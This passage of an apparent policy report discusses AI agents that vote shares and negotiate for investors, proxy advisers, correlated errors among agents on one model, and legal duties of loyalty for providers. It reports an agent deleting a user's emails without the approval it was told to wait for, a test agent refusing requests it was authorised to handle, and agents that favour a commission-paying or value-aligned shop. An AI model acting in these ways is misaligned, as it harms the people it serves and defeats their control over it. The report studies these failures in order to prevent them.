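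Adding the points assumes that she values each part of the letter separately. If she would accept fuel reporting only alongside a 7% target, she has to say so. Her agent should also keep the scores private, because opponents who knew her limits could push it to the worst deal she would accept.

The limits are safer outside the agent's prompt, because nobody can argue the agent out of them there. The Stanford software enforced deals after the models had answered, and a provider could enforce refusals in the same way. A separate model that hadn't seen the discussion could check whether each proposed text asked airlines to reduce flights. The agent couldn't accept any text that failed the check.

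Predicting her response is the most ambitious policy and has the weakest evidence behind it. A simple version of a standard model of opinion change puts her new position at

(1 − *s*) × her starting position + *s* × the group's position,

where *s* is her susceptibility to the group. If she starts at 9 out of 10 and the group is at 4, a susceptibility of 0.3 would leave her at 7.5, while 0.8 would take her down to 5. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found average susceptibilities above 80% when it fitted a model of this kind to discussions among AI agents. An agent that used its own susceptibility in place of hers would probably give away too much.

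A single number is also too crude, because she might give way easily on reporting rules but never on jobs. To learn the difference, the agent would need to see her in several discussions, including some in which she didn't change her mind. Until its predictions are more accurate than assuming she never changes her mind, it should use them only to choose what to ask her.

Adjourning to ask her gives the most reliable answer and needs the least advance information. Robert's Rules has a motion for this, to postpone a question to a certain time. The agent should send her the exact words of the best arguments on both sides, because its own summary could slant her answer. It should leave out how many people support each side, at least until she has replied, so that she responds to the reasons rather than the majority.

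However, the rest of the group has to wait while an agent consults its principal. If ten members send agents and each agent needs to ask its principal about one point in ten, about 65% of points will cause at least one delay. A group could avoid most of these delays by scheduling a single break, after the arguments have been made but before the final vote, for all the agents to send their questions at once.

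For the letter, the investor would do best to combine these policies. Her agent can make trades among the points she has scored, within limits the software enforces, and hold her position on everything else. When an argument bears on her reason for an exception, as the one about fuel reporting does, the agent should wait until the break and ask her about it. If she doesn't answer in time, the agent should keep airlines out of any text it accepts and send her the argument so she can decide what it should say next time.

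## Preventing one adviser's defaults from replacing clients' views

The investor's provider would probably run thousands of agents on the same language model. If that model misreads a proposal or has a strong default on some subject, many of the agents will make the same mistake. Fund managers have faced a similar risk for decades, because most of them buy voting advice from one of two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

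### How recommendations became default votes

The advisers' business grew out of rules meant to protect savers. In 1988 the US Department of Labor wrote in its "Avon letter" that a pension plan's manager acts as a fiduciary when it votes the plan's shares, and must vote for the exclusive benefit of the plan's members. The SEC applied the principle in a 2003 rule, which requires any manager with voting authority to adopt policies designed to serve clients' best interests and deal with conflicts of interest (Asaro, Altman and Daniel, *SEC Investment Management Director Questions 'Vote-All' Proxy Practices*).

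A manager has a conflict when, for example, it votes on the pay of a chief executive whose company is also its client. In 2004 letters to ISS and a smaller adviser, Egan-Jones, the SEC's staff indicated that a manager could avoid such conflicts by handing the vote to a proxy adviser. The letters have since been withdrawn. Brian Daly, who runs the SEC division that oversees investment managers, recounts this history in his speech of 8 January 2026, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*. He said that managers went on to outsource ordinary votes too, and that the SEC was too slow to step in.

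The SEC never required managers to vote on everything, and in 2003 it said that a manager could skip a vote that would cost the client more than it was worth. But nearly all managers adopted policies of voting every proxy, and hiring an adviser was the cheapest way to do so. Many now use the adviser's recommendation as their default vote. They can override it, but Daly remarked on "how much effort it takes, in any situation, to override a default setting".

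These defaults matter because institutions cast most of the votes. *The Big Thumb on the Scale* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) reports that institutions owned 70% of the shares in American public companies and voted 91% of them, while individuals owned 30% and voted 29%. Institutions therefore cast about 88% of all votes. *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (2026) reports that ISS has more than 1,500 institutional clients, which vote at 50,000 meetings around the world.

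### Benchmark and custom policies

Each adviser has had a benchmark policy, which produces the same recommendations for every client that uses it. A client can also pay the adviser to apply a custom policy to each proposal, whose rules can be quite detailed. For example, if the benchmark would oppose a director for sitting on too many boards, a fund might tell its adviser to support that director anyway if the board oversees environmental risks well.

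*Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) examines how clients use the two kinds of policy, with Glass Lewis data on 25,046 funds and more than 31,000 American shareholder meetings between 2011 and 2017. About 80% of the funds received custom advice. Glass Lewis's software fills in each fund's ballot from the fund's chosen policy. If nobody at the fund votes, the software submits the ballot on a date the fund has chosen, usually four days before the meeting. Fund staff submitted only 36% of ballots themselves.

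Hu and colleagues could not see the custom recommendations, so they estimated how often these differed from the benchmark. They counted how many of the ballots that the software submitted automatically matched the benchmark on every item, because those ballots must follow the fund's policy.

| Automatically submitted ballots that matched the benchmark | Funds on the benchmark | Funds with custom policies |
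|---|---|---|
| All meetings | 95.4% | 74.5% |
| Meetings with an environmental or social proposal | about 95% | 58.6% |
| Meetings with a governance proposal | about 95% | 62.6% |

The figures for funds on the benchmark are below 100% because staff happened to submit some of those ballots by hand on the automatic date. The 21-point gap shows that custom policies change votes, and the wider gap on environmental and social proposals shows that they do so most where investors disagree. But funds at institutions that made only a few changes still matched the benchmark on 80% to 90% of ballots.

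A fund can therefore depart from its adviser's benchmark without anyone at the fund reading the proposal. This is less worrying if somebody thought carefully about the policy. Hu and colleagues also found that when a meeting was contentious, funds with custom policies increased their voting by hand more than other funds did. They seem to have used the rules for routine items and saved their attention for difficult ones. The investor's agent should use the investor's attention in roughly the same way.

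### How much a recommendation changes the result

It is hard to show that a recommendation changes votes, because ISS tends to oppose pay plans that shareholders would dislike anyway. *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Shen, 2016) avoids this problem by using a cutoff in ISS's voting guidelines. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly alike, but ISS is more likely to oppose those on one side of it. For example, crossing the cutoff might raise the chance of a negative recommendation by 20 percentage points and lower average support by 5 points. If nothing else changes at the cutoff, a negative recommendation must lower support by 5 / 0.20, or 25 points.

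Those inputs are invented, but Malenko and Shen did find that an opposing ISS recommendation lowered support by 25 points in votes on executive pay in 2010 and 2011, which could turn 90% support into 65%. The estimate describes companies near the cutoff, and it doesn't show that investors obeyed ISS blindly, since some may have read its report and agreed. The largest managers don't always follow the advisers, and at least some of them must have ignored both in ExxonMobil's vote on moving to Texas.

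### Whether funds vote as their investors would

Even a manager that ignores every adviser may not vote as its own investors would. Zytnick (2022), in *Do Mutual Funds Represent Individual Investors?*, could test this because some people who own mutual funds also own company shares directly, and vote them. The data came from Broadridge, the firm that handled shareholder voting for nearly all American brokers, and covered 80 million accounts that held funds between 2015 and 2017. About a sixth of them also held shares directly. Zytnick compared how often each fund supported social and environmental proposals with how often its investors supported them on their own shares:

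fund's support = β₀ + β₁ × average support among its investors.

A β₁ of 1 means that a fund whose investors are 10 points more favourable is also 10 points more favourable, while a β₁ of 0 means that investors' views do not predict the fund's votes.

The funds looked representative overall, with a β₁ of about 0.9, almost entirely because of a few funds that advertise an environmental or social mission. These made up only 1.5% of funds and 0.6% of people's holdings. Once Zytnick accounted for them, β₁ fell by 0.888, almost to zero. Among the other funds, support for these proposals ranged from 0% to about 70%, while the average investor in nearly every fund supported about 30%. A later version, Zytnick (2024), reaches the same conclusion.

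Overall, individuals and funds supported these proposals at similar rates. But individual investors' votes did not match those of their own funds, as would happen if funds were assigned to investors at random.

Zytnick attributes this to investors' limited attention. A fund with "sustainable" in its name is easy to find, but its voting record is not. People with more money in a fund were better matched to its votes. Investors probably do have views. Someone who supported one such proposal was 48 points more likely to support another at a different company the following year, which made individuals more consistent than the funds.

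In the average fund, only about 8% of investors had voted any shares of their own during the three years, so the comparison may not reflect what the rest think. To check this, Zytnick used the 2016 presidential vote in each investor's postcode area as a rough guide to their politics and found the same pattern. A fund can also have good reasons to disagree with its investors when it knows more about the company, so Zytnick concentrated on social and environmental proposals, which depend more on what people think a company is for.

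### The case for and against the advisers

Critics of the advisers complain about inaccurate data, conflicts of interest and a one-size-fits-all approach, according to *Proxy Advisory Firms*, an article in the *Journal of Finance*. The Manhattan Institute's *Proxy Advisors and Market Power* adds that managers who automatically follow the advisers' recommendations ("robovoting") pass their fiduciary authority to two private firms that control more than 90% of the market. Some critics also see a political slant. *Market for Proxy Advice* (2025) argues that the recommendations appear to favour socially responsible investors, a fairly narrow group. Zytnick's data support this for ISS, which backed social and environmental proposals more often than either funds or individuals did, but Glass Lewis backed them about as often as those two groups.

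The advisers' defenders answer that institutions are sophisticated customers, "free to choose whether and how to employ proxy advisory firms". Hu and colleagues quote ISS's general counsel, who described the firm's job as applying each client's chosen policy and reported that about 86% of the shares for which it processed votes in 2022 belonged to clients with custom policies. Managers might also vote worse without an adviser. Hu and colleagues warn that banning pre-filled ballots, which regulators have considered, could push managers back to the benchmark and leave them less time for the most important votes.

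This is a good defence against the charge that advisers give every client the same advice, but it only concerns the adviser's clients, who are mostly managers. A custom policy brings the votes closer to the manager's views, which Zytnick's results suggest are largely unrelated to the investors' views. A carefully customised fund could therefore represent the investor with the aviation exception just as badly as one that copied ISS.

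### Advisers under pressure in 2025 and 2026

American regulators tightened the rules on proxy advisers in 2020 and rescinded most of the changes in 2022. In November 2025, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said the agency would propose new rules for the advisers, according to PYMNTS's *SEC to Propose Corporate Governance Rules to Stop 'Weaponization of Shareholder Proposals'*. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order accusing the advisers of promoting "radical politically-motivated agendas" and directing the SEC to consider making them register and disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest.

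The order also raised the question of when managers who share an adviser become a "group", a legal status that brings extra disclosure duties for investors who act together. Asaro and colleagues find this idea strange, because two managers who don't know about each other can hardly be acting together. If regulators adopted it, people whose agents run on the same language model might also count as a group.

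Glass Lewis had already announced in October 2025 that it would drop its benchmark recommendations. It plans to have clients choose instead among "perspectives" by 2027, such as a management-aligned one and one focused on sustainability, according to ICR's *Proxy Advisory Firms Rebuilding Stewardship*. This removes the single default, though many clients could still choose the same perspective. Mondaq's *Glass Lewis Abandons Benchmark Voting Policies* notes that the recommendations may also become harder for the public to see.

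ISS has kept its benchmark, but from 2026 it judges proposals on climate, diversity, human rights and political spending case by case, where it used to generally support them (Braswell, *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*). A fund that followed the benchmark automatically could therefore start voting differently on climate without anyone at the fund deciding to. An AI proxy's votes could change in the same way whenever its provider replaces the model. Before switching, the provider can run last year's ballots through the new model and notify the clients whose votes would have changed.

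In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset managers, who look after more than $4.5 trillion, stopped using outside advisers for American shareholder votes. They now use Proxy IQ, an AI system built inside the bank, which analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers. JPMorgan described itself in a company memo as the first major investment firm to do this, according to ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*.

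It is still unclear whether Proxy IQ changed how JPMorgan votes. Mutual funds must publish their votes, so researchers can compare votes before and after the switch, but a simple comparison would mislead. Randall (2026) reports in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* that the number of environmental and social proposals put to a vote fell by 47% between the 2025 and 2026 seasons, and that average support for shareholder proposals of all kinds rose from 24.3% to 27.9%. Researchers would need to check whether JPMorgan's votes diverged after the switch from those of managers that kept their advisers, looking only at proposals both voted on.

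In his January speech, Daly encouraged other managers to consider AI. He imagined an agent that reads hundreds of proxy statements, compares them with a manager's stated values and recommends votes, "pretty much, for free". He added that people would have to train the agent and review its output, and that AI should enhance human judgement without replacing it. He also asked whether clients should worry when a manager's record on non-routine matters is nearly identical to an adviser's standard policy. Clients should ask the same about an AI agent whose votes are nearly identical to its model's defaults.

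The Justice Department added to the pressure on 5 August 2026 by withdrawing a 1987 letter that said it had "no current intention" of challenging ISS's business under competition law. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026), the department withdrew the letter because ISS now sells consulting to companies, which the letter had assumed it would not do, and because the two big advisers dominate the market. The withdrawal doesn't accuse ISS of breaking the law, and the department said that following an adviser's recommendation does not by itself raise competition concerns. Five states have also sued ISS over its approach to sustainability, but no court has ruled on their allegations.

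On 23 September, Glass Lewis completed a merger with Clarity AI, which sells sustainability data and AI analysis. Dina (2026), in *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*, writes that the combined platform will link investment analysis to voting.

Rules for the advisers have come more slowly. Daly said in late July that SEC staff were working on policy for how managers vote, according to Dechert's *SEC's Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* (2026).

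A separate proposal from September, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), could affect the investor more directly. It would let state law and companies' own documents determine the role of shareholder proposals, so her agent might have fewer climate proposals to vote on. It would also give a company more discretion to vote her proxy on proposals it had left out of its proxy materials unless she opted out, so her agent would have another default to watch.

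### Thousands of agents on one model

If every client's AI proxy runs on the same model, the proxies can all make the same mistakes, even though each takes instructions from its own client. Taking instructions directly from investors may therefore not solve the problem that custom policies leave.

Suppose a proposal is titled "Report on climate costs" but asks a company to abandon its emissions targets. A model that relies on the title will vote yes for every client who supports climate action. Each client may get a personal explanation that quotes her own words, so the votes will look like thousands of individual decisions even though one misreading produced them all. Clients of a proxy adviser at least know when they have chosen its benchmark.

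The damage depends on how strongly the agents' errors are correlated. Suppose 10,000 investors have equal stakes in a fund, and each agent has a 10% chance of voting wrongly, with mistakes equally likely in either direction. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's error, *n* the number of agents and ρ the correlation between any two agents' errors. The variance of the error in the fund's total is then

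σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

Here σ² is 0.1. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the total will typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points. If ρ is only 0.1, the total will typically be off by about 10 points, enough to change the result of a fairly close vote. The 10,000 agents then average out their errors no better than ten independent agents would. Adding more clients hardly helps, because the term ρ doesn't shrink as *n* grows.

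A shared model is also easier to manipulate. Companies already study the advisers' guidelines before they write their pay plans, and Braswell suggests that companies stay close to investors "and their AI". A company that knew which model the agents used could test drafts of its proxy statement on it until the model favoured the board, and a passage that swayed one agent would probably sway many others.

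Managers who build their own systems, as JPMorgan has, may make different mistakes. But if several build on the same company's model, their errors could be correlated even though they share no adviser.

### Comparing votes across clients

The provider can check for this problem by counting how often votes differ between clients whose instructions differ. Hu and colleagues made a similar comparison between funds with and without custom policies.

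For each proposal, a reviewer who hasn't seen the votes would pick pairs of clients whose instructions clearly call for opposite votes. If a pair's agents vote the same way, at least one of those votes is wrong. If that happens in 70 of 100 pairs, at least 70 of the 200 votes are wrong, whatever explanations the agents gave. Different priorities aren't enough to make a pair, because an investor who worries about airline jobs and one who cares only about returns might both oppose the same measure.

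The provider should also compare pairs whose instructions call for the same vote, because agents can differ by chance. The table shows the percentage of pairs that would vote differently under four simple assumptions about the agents.

| How the agents behave | Opposite instructions | Matching instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Follow instructions, with 5% random mistakes | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Ignore instructions and all vote yes | 0% | 0% |
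| Ignore instructions and vote yes 70% of the time at random | 42% | 42% |
| Follow instructions but all misread the proposal | 100% | 0% |

If the two percentages are close, the instructions are having little effect. The provider should look at each proposal separately, because an average over a season could hide one proposal on which every agent voted the same way. It should also finish the comparison before submitting any votes. The ten days' notice in the investor's mandate leaves time for that.

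Agents that all misread a proposal get a perfect score on this count, because they still cast opposite votes for clients with opposite views. In the "climate costs" example, the agents vote yes for every supporter of climate action and no for every opponent, and every vote is wrong. To catch this, the reviewer has to read the proposal itself and write down how each group of clients should vote. The provider could have a model from another company do the same, though the title may mislead both models if they were trained on similar text.

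A provider can afford to have a reviewer read each proposal carefully, because one reading serves all the clients with a vote on it, even thousands of them. Proxy advisers built their business on the same saving, but here the reviewer's reading doesn't become any client's default vote. If the reading conflicts with the agents' votes, the provider holds those votes back until someone has worked out which is wrong.

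## Holding the agent and its provider to a duty of loyalty

The investor relies on her provider to check its agents' votes, but the provider may have reasons to leave some mistakes uncorrected. Suppose it also sells software to airlines, much as the proxy adviser ISS sells consulting to companies. If its agents began to favour airline boards, it might be slow to investigate. Human agents face similar temptations, so the law imposes duties on them.

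### What a human proxy owes

Suppose she had hired an accountant to vote her shares. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) lists the duties he would owe her under the American Law Institute's rules.

He owes her loyalty, so he can't take money from an airline for supporting its board. Kolt adds that loyalty also covers confidential information, so he can't trade airline shares on what she has told him about her employer. He owes her care, which means reading a proposal before voting on it, and using an accountant's skill if it concerns the company's accounts. He must obey her lawful instructions, such as sending airline votes back to her. He also owes her disclosure, so he should tell her if he prepares an airline's tax returns.

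If a human agent breaks these duties, he can lose his pay and a court can order him to pay damages. If he keeps them, the person he represents has to cover his expenses. The duty of loyalty also spares her from writing a separate clause against every way he might profit at her expense.

### Pay, monitoring and penalties

People usually keep their agents in line with pay, monitoring and penalties. Kolt explains why all of these work poorly on software.

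An accountant who earns a share of her returns has a reason to vote well, but software has no use for money. A developer could train an agent to care about its own finances, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, points out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve. Better pay also helps only when an agent could do the job but isn't trying, and AI agents often fail because they can't do it well.

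An agent is hard to monitor because it can cast hundreds of votes in the time it takes the person it represents to read one proposal. The provider could have a second AI system watch the first, but that system can make mistakes too, and people who trust it may stop checking the agent themselves. The person can dismiss the agent, but the threat of dismissal, damages or disgrace deters only someone who cares about avoiding them.

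The companies behind the agent do care about their customers and reputations, and a court can take their money. So the old incentives for loyalty can still work if the law applies them to the company. Software is also easier to study than an accountant in some ways. It can log everything it does, and researchers can run experiments on it, such as having it vote the same ballot fifty times, each time for a different client and with no memory of the previous votes.

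Desai and Riedl would use agency law as a list of harms that engineers should build agents to avoid. Some of the protection can come from outside the agent, and they emphasise the interfaces through which programs use other companies' services, because those services can require proof of authority before acting. A voting platform could reject every ballot her agent submitted at an airline, whatever the agent had decided.

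Other protection has to come from training. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, but Desai and Riedl show that a model with these traits can still be disloyal. In their example, a user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for less than $450. The agent buys one for $350, although another shop sells the identical model for $300. It may have chosen the more expensive shop because that shop pays the agent's company a commission, or because the shop campaigns against animal cruelty, which fits the values the agent learned in training. Either way, the agent has been helpful, but the user has unknowingly paid $50 more than necessary. Desai and Riedl would therefore add loyalty to the list, along with disclosure that an AI agent is acting for someone.

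The animal cruelty version is closer to what could happen with a proxy. An agent that votes yes because that is its model's default gains nothing for itself or its provider, but it still puts someone else's values ahead of the investor's.

### Whom an AI agent serves

The accountant takes instructions only from her, but at least three parties shape an AI agent: the developer that trains the model, the company that hosts the agent and writes its standing instructions, and the user. The user may never see what the other two have told it.

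OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. Desai and Riedl examine the February 2025 version, since revised, which put the platform's and developer's instructions ahead of the user's. In one of its examples, a customer asks a shop's assistant for a competitor's product, and the assistant offers the shop's own products instead. Desai and Riedl conclude that such an assistant would legally be the shop's agent. If a fund manager hosted the investor's agent on these terms, a hidden instruction to favour the fund's own policy would take priority over her mandate.

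Human agents sometimes serve several people too. Kolt notes that a trustee may have to treat several beneficiaries impartially, and that an agent can act for principals whose interests conflict if all of them consent. But a popular AI agent might need consent from millions of people. Kolt also quotes the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, who warn that a fiduciary with sharply opposed loyalties "teeters on the edge of contradiction".

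Kolt wants AI agents to promote a wider range of interests than their users' alone, because a perfectly loyal agent could do a lot of harm to everyone else. An agent running its user's online shop, for example, might overcharge customers or buy from suppliers that pollute. Considering wider interests makes sense for a shop, whose customers have no say in how the agent treats them, but less sense for a shareholder vote, because the other shareholders have votes of their own. If an investor's proxy also gave weight to their interests, those interests would be counted twice.

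### Disloyal or just mistaken

An agent can lack loyalty, fidelity, or both. It is disloyal if it serves its provider at the principal's expense, and it lacks fidelity if it misreads what the principal wants.

In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta asked an agent built on the open-source system OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) reports that the agent deleted them without waiting, but nobody gained from it. By contrast, the investor's agent could cast every vote exactly as she would while its provider sold her record to companies that wanted to know which shareholders might oppose them. The agent would still pass any test that compared its votes with hers.

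The remedies differ as well. A longer interview may help an agent that misreads her, but it would give a disloyal provider more information about her to sell. But Goodman (2026) warns in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that it may be difficult to tell a plausible mistake about a user's wishes from self-dealing. If the investor's agent supports an airline's board, the provider can say that the agent misunderstood her exception.

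### Making providers fiduciaries

Genasci Smith and colleagues, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, want the law to treat the developers and deployers of agents as fiduciaries. They doubt that courts will do this on their own. The law treats software as a tool of the person using it, and users don't control developers directly enough to count as their principals. Putting the duty on the agent itself wouldn't help either, because software has no assets to pay a judgment with.

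Their proposal would impose at least four obligations on the investor's provider. The provider would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, such as its sales to airlines. It couldn't let the agent steer her towards the provider's own products or partners in ways that materially harmed her. It could use what she told the agent only to carry out her instructions, unless she gave informed consent to another use. It would also need her approval before certain high-stakes actions, such as financial ones.

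The approval rule could defeat the purpose of a proxy if every vote counted as high-stakes. Genasci Smith and colleagues don't want people to approve every step, so lawmakers would have to say which votes need approval. The exclusions in her mandate are one possible model.

The duty would apply only while an agent was acting for someone, and only to the task she had given it. Genasci Smith and colleagues borrow this limit from the 1974 American pensions law, which makes companies fiduciaries only to the extent that they perform certain functions. They would start with finance and healthcare, where many professionals already owe such duties. They don't think disclosure is enough, because users can't see the options an agent passed over. Private lawsuits wouldn't be enough either, because each user loses only a little and seldom finds out.

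Their brief appeared in August 2026, when a bill that would impose similar duties was already before the Senate. Senator Mark Warner published a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June and introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051, and it went to the Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill would let people appoint AI agents to deal with large online platforms for them. Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which could remove them from the register.

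The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) forbids an agent to act against the user's "directions or reasonable expectations". It also requires the care of an ordinarily prudent person and bans the use of the user's data for advertising or any other secondary commercial purpose. The user couldn't waive these duties, even by agreeing to the provider's terms of service. The draft's data rule is stricter than the Stanford proposal's, which would allow other uses with informed consent. The stricter rule also seems wiser, because many people would click "agree" without reading.

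The draft's loyalty clause has a gap. It prohibits conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", but the draft defines a custodial user agent as software, and a commission benefits the software's provider. The provider's own duty is to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and a pattern of violations would count against it. A court could probably deal with most self-dealing through the user's reasonable expectations, but naming the provider in the clause would be simpler.

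The draft also covers only platforms with more than 50 million American customers, so it would not cover the investor's agent unless she voted through a platform that large.

### Vagueness, cost and verification

Critics can fairly ask what loyalty requires of a machine. Kolt writes that turning the duty into rules for AI is, on some level, the alignment problem, that of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. An engineer can't work out from the phrase "reasonable expectations" how an agent should treat a proposal on aircraft loans.

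One answer is to write down the clearest duties. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) suggests that providers promise specific behaviour that outsiders can check, such as never letting a seller's commission influence a recommendation without disclosing it. The investor's provider could promise to take no money from any company whose shares its agents vote. A general duty would still be useful for schemes that nobody foresaw when writing the promises.

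A duty of loyalty also costs money. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's duties to strain businesses that rely on advertising and user profiles, and to push them towards subscriptions or flat fees. Paying for a loyal proxy may be worthwhile for the investor, but people with small holdings might not pay for one.

In April 2026 Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that none accepted a duty of loyalty. All four left users with most of the risk of relying on the product. Yet providers can evidently accept such duties when their customers insist on them. Companies that sell software to law firms routinely agree to act as the firms' confidential agents, because otherwise the firms' clients could lose the legal privilege that protects their communications.

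Verification is the most serious of these problems. Goodman points out that engineers can't yet produce a reliable record of why an agent did what it did. Warner's draft relies partly on independent certifiers, whose approval would create a presumption that the provider had complied. The draft excludes a certifier that earns most of its revenue from a single provider, but a certifier could still earn all its revenue from several providers.

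An auditor doesn't always need to know an agent's reasons, though, because disloyalty should leave a pattern in its mistakes. Suppose the provider's agents make 60 mistakes at companies that buy its software, and 42 of them favour the board, while at other companies only half do. If the agents treated both groups alike and each mistake was independent, 42 or more would favour the board only about 0.1% of the time. But agents on one model tend to make the same mistakes, and the provider's customers may be unusual in other ways, so the difference would only be a reason to look more closely.

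The auditor could then rerun the same ballots without the host's instructions, and once more with the companies' names changed. If the tilt disappears without the instructions, they probably caused it. If it disappears only when the names change, the model itself is probably biased towards those companies. The investor couldn't do any of this with her own few dozen votes.

### Agents that refused to act

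Greenwood also built a loyalty test with 40 consumer and 7 business scenarios. The agent was GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. Its prompt set out its duties and the limits of its authority, such as spending no more than $200 at a time. Seven automatic checks tested for particular behaviours, such as asking the user to confirm a purchase, and another language model judged whether the response matched what a loyal agent should do.

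The agent passed all 7 business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer ones. In all seven failures, it refused something it had authority to do. When asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it answered that its authority covered only transactions with certain vendors. It declined to recommend a restaurant for a similar reason. The prompt limited what the agent could buy, but the agent applied that limit to other requests too.

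A proxy could easily go wrong in the same way. The investor's mandate has a long list of exclusions, and an over-cautious agent might abstain on ordinary climate proposals just because the text mentions an airline, which would help nobody, least of all her. Her provider should therefore test for votes the agent wrongly refuses to cast as well as votes it wrongly casts.

The agent's perfect scores are weak evidence. It passed the check on confirming purchases in all 47 scenarios, but the check also passed it when it refused to act, because there was no purchase to confirm. An agent that refused every request could apparently have passed too. Only three scenarios were scored for conflicts of interest. The agent passed all three, which is compatible with a true pass rate as low as 29%. An earlier version of the conflict check had also passed the agent on a scenario that never told it about the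 commission it was supposed to disclose. Greenwood found that error and changed the result to "not applicable".

The test also made loyalty easy, because the prompt told the agent to be loyal and, in one of the conflict scenarios, the user's own message mentioned the commission. A disloyal provider would hide the commission and tell the agent to favour the provider's partner. A harder test would do the same and record whether the agent followed the instruction, refused or told the user.

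### Equal loyalty and unequal agents

Even if every agent passed a test like that, some would represent their principals better than others. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each agent then had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

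All the agents in that market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. The company also ran three other versions of the market, whose trades nobody carried out, and didn't tell participants how the versions differed. In two of them, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. The table compares how people did with each model.

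| | With Opus rather than Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed | 2.07 more per person |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher, which could be chance |
| Fairness of deals, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05, against 4.06 with Haiku |

The median item sold for only $12, so these are large differences. People made a little over five trades each in the real market, so at about $2.50 a trade, a weaker agent would have cost someone around $14 of their $100. Anthropic warns that this may overstate the gap if Opus agents also found better opportunities. In the clearest case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

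Participants didn't clearly notice the difference. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, but it is also compatible with anywhere from about 40% to 80% of people preferring Opus, so a larger study might find that many do notice. But these participants could compare their results side by side. Someone with a single agent would see only that her bike had sold for $38, which sounds reasonable for a broken bike.

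Telling agents to bargain hard didn't help much either. Sellers who did so got no significantly higher prices once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices, and buyers who did so paid no less. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) did find that prompting affects how well agents negotiate, so the effect may depend on the setting. It also cites Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found similar results on model size.

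As far as anyone can tell, the Haiku agents were loyally trying to get the best deal for their principals and were just worse at it. Using a strong model didn't guarantee faithful representation either, since one participant's Opus agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

A weaker agent harms its principal in a ballot mainly by getting more of her votes wrong, but in a negotiation a stronger agent can also exploit it. When the investor's agent helps draft the letter on emissions, another member's stronger agent might persuade it to give up the 7% target for very little in return. In the Stanford class's simulated legislature, every agent ran on the same model, so nobody had this advantage.

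A duty of loyalty is awkward for a provider that sells both a basic and a premium agent, because its clients may end up bargaining with each other. In Project Deal, Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, though differences in what they sold may explain part of the gap. A provider that charges more for the better model is therefore selling some clients an advantage over others. An accountant who bargained for both sides and tried harder for the one who paid more would face serious consequences. The American Law Institute's rules forbid an agent to support the other side in a principal's transaction, but Kolt does not settle how they should apply when one company runs both agents.

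A group drafting a letter could require everyone to use the same model, but then everyone's agent would make the same mistakes. It could also settle the main points by a vote, where bargaining skill matters less. If the investor's agent has to bargain, she should ask her provider to replay some of its negotiations with the best model available and tell her how much better she would have done. Anthropic could measure how much worse people did with a weaker agent only because it ran the same market more than once.

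## Reporting back, correcting errors and ending the authority

Even a loyal agent running on the best model will get some of the investor's votes wrong, and she can't correct a vote she never hears about. The best field evidence on whether people check what their agents have done comes from Habermolt, the website where agents deliberate for absent users, and most of its users don't check.

### How Habermolt works

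A Habermolt agent interviews its user, keeps a memory of her views and takes part in discussions without her. She sets a "heartbeat", a schedule on which it looks for new discussions to join, so it may join one she doesn't know exists. It writes an opinion in her name, ranks the statements that agents have proposed, and can propose a statement for the whole group to adopt. If she sends it to a particular discussion herself, it interviews her about the topic first.

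The platform picks the winning statement with the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time and selects any statement that beats all the others. If a new statement arrives after an agent has ranked the others, the platform puts it in the middle of that agent's list until the agent next revises the list. Low and colleagues call this an unbiased starting position, but neither the user nor her agent chose that part of her ballot.

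Once a week, the platform emails each user about something her agent has done. A language model compares every action she hasn't reviewed with the agent's memory of her, scores the risk that the action misrepresents her, and puts the riskiest one at the top of the email. A link takes her to a page where she can edit the opinion, ask for a rewrite or withdraw it. The platform then recalculates the winner.

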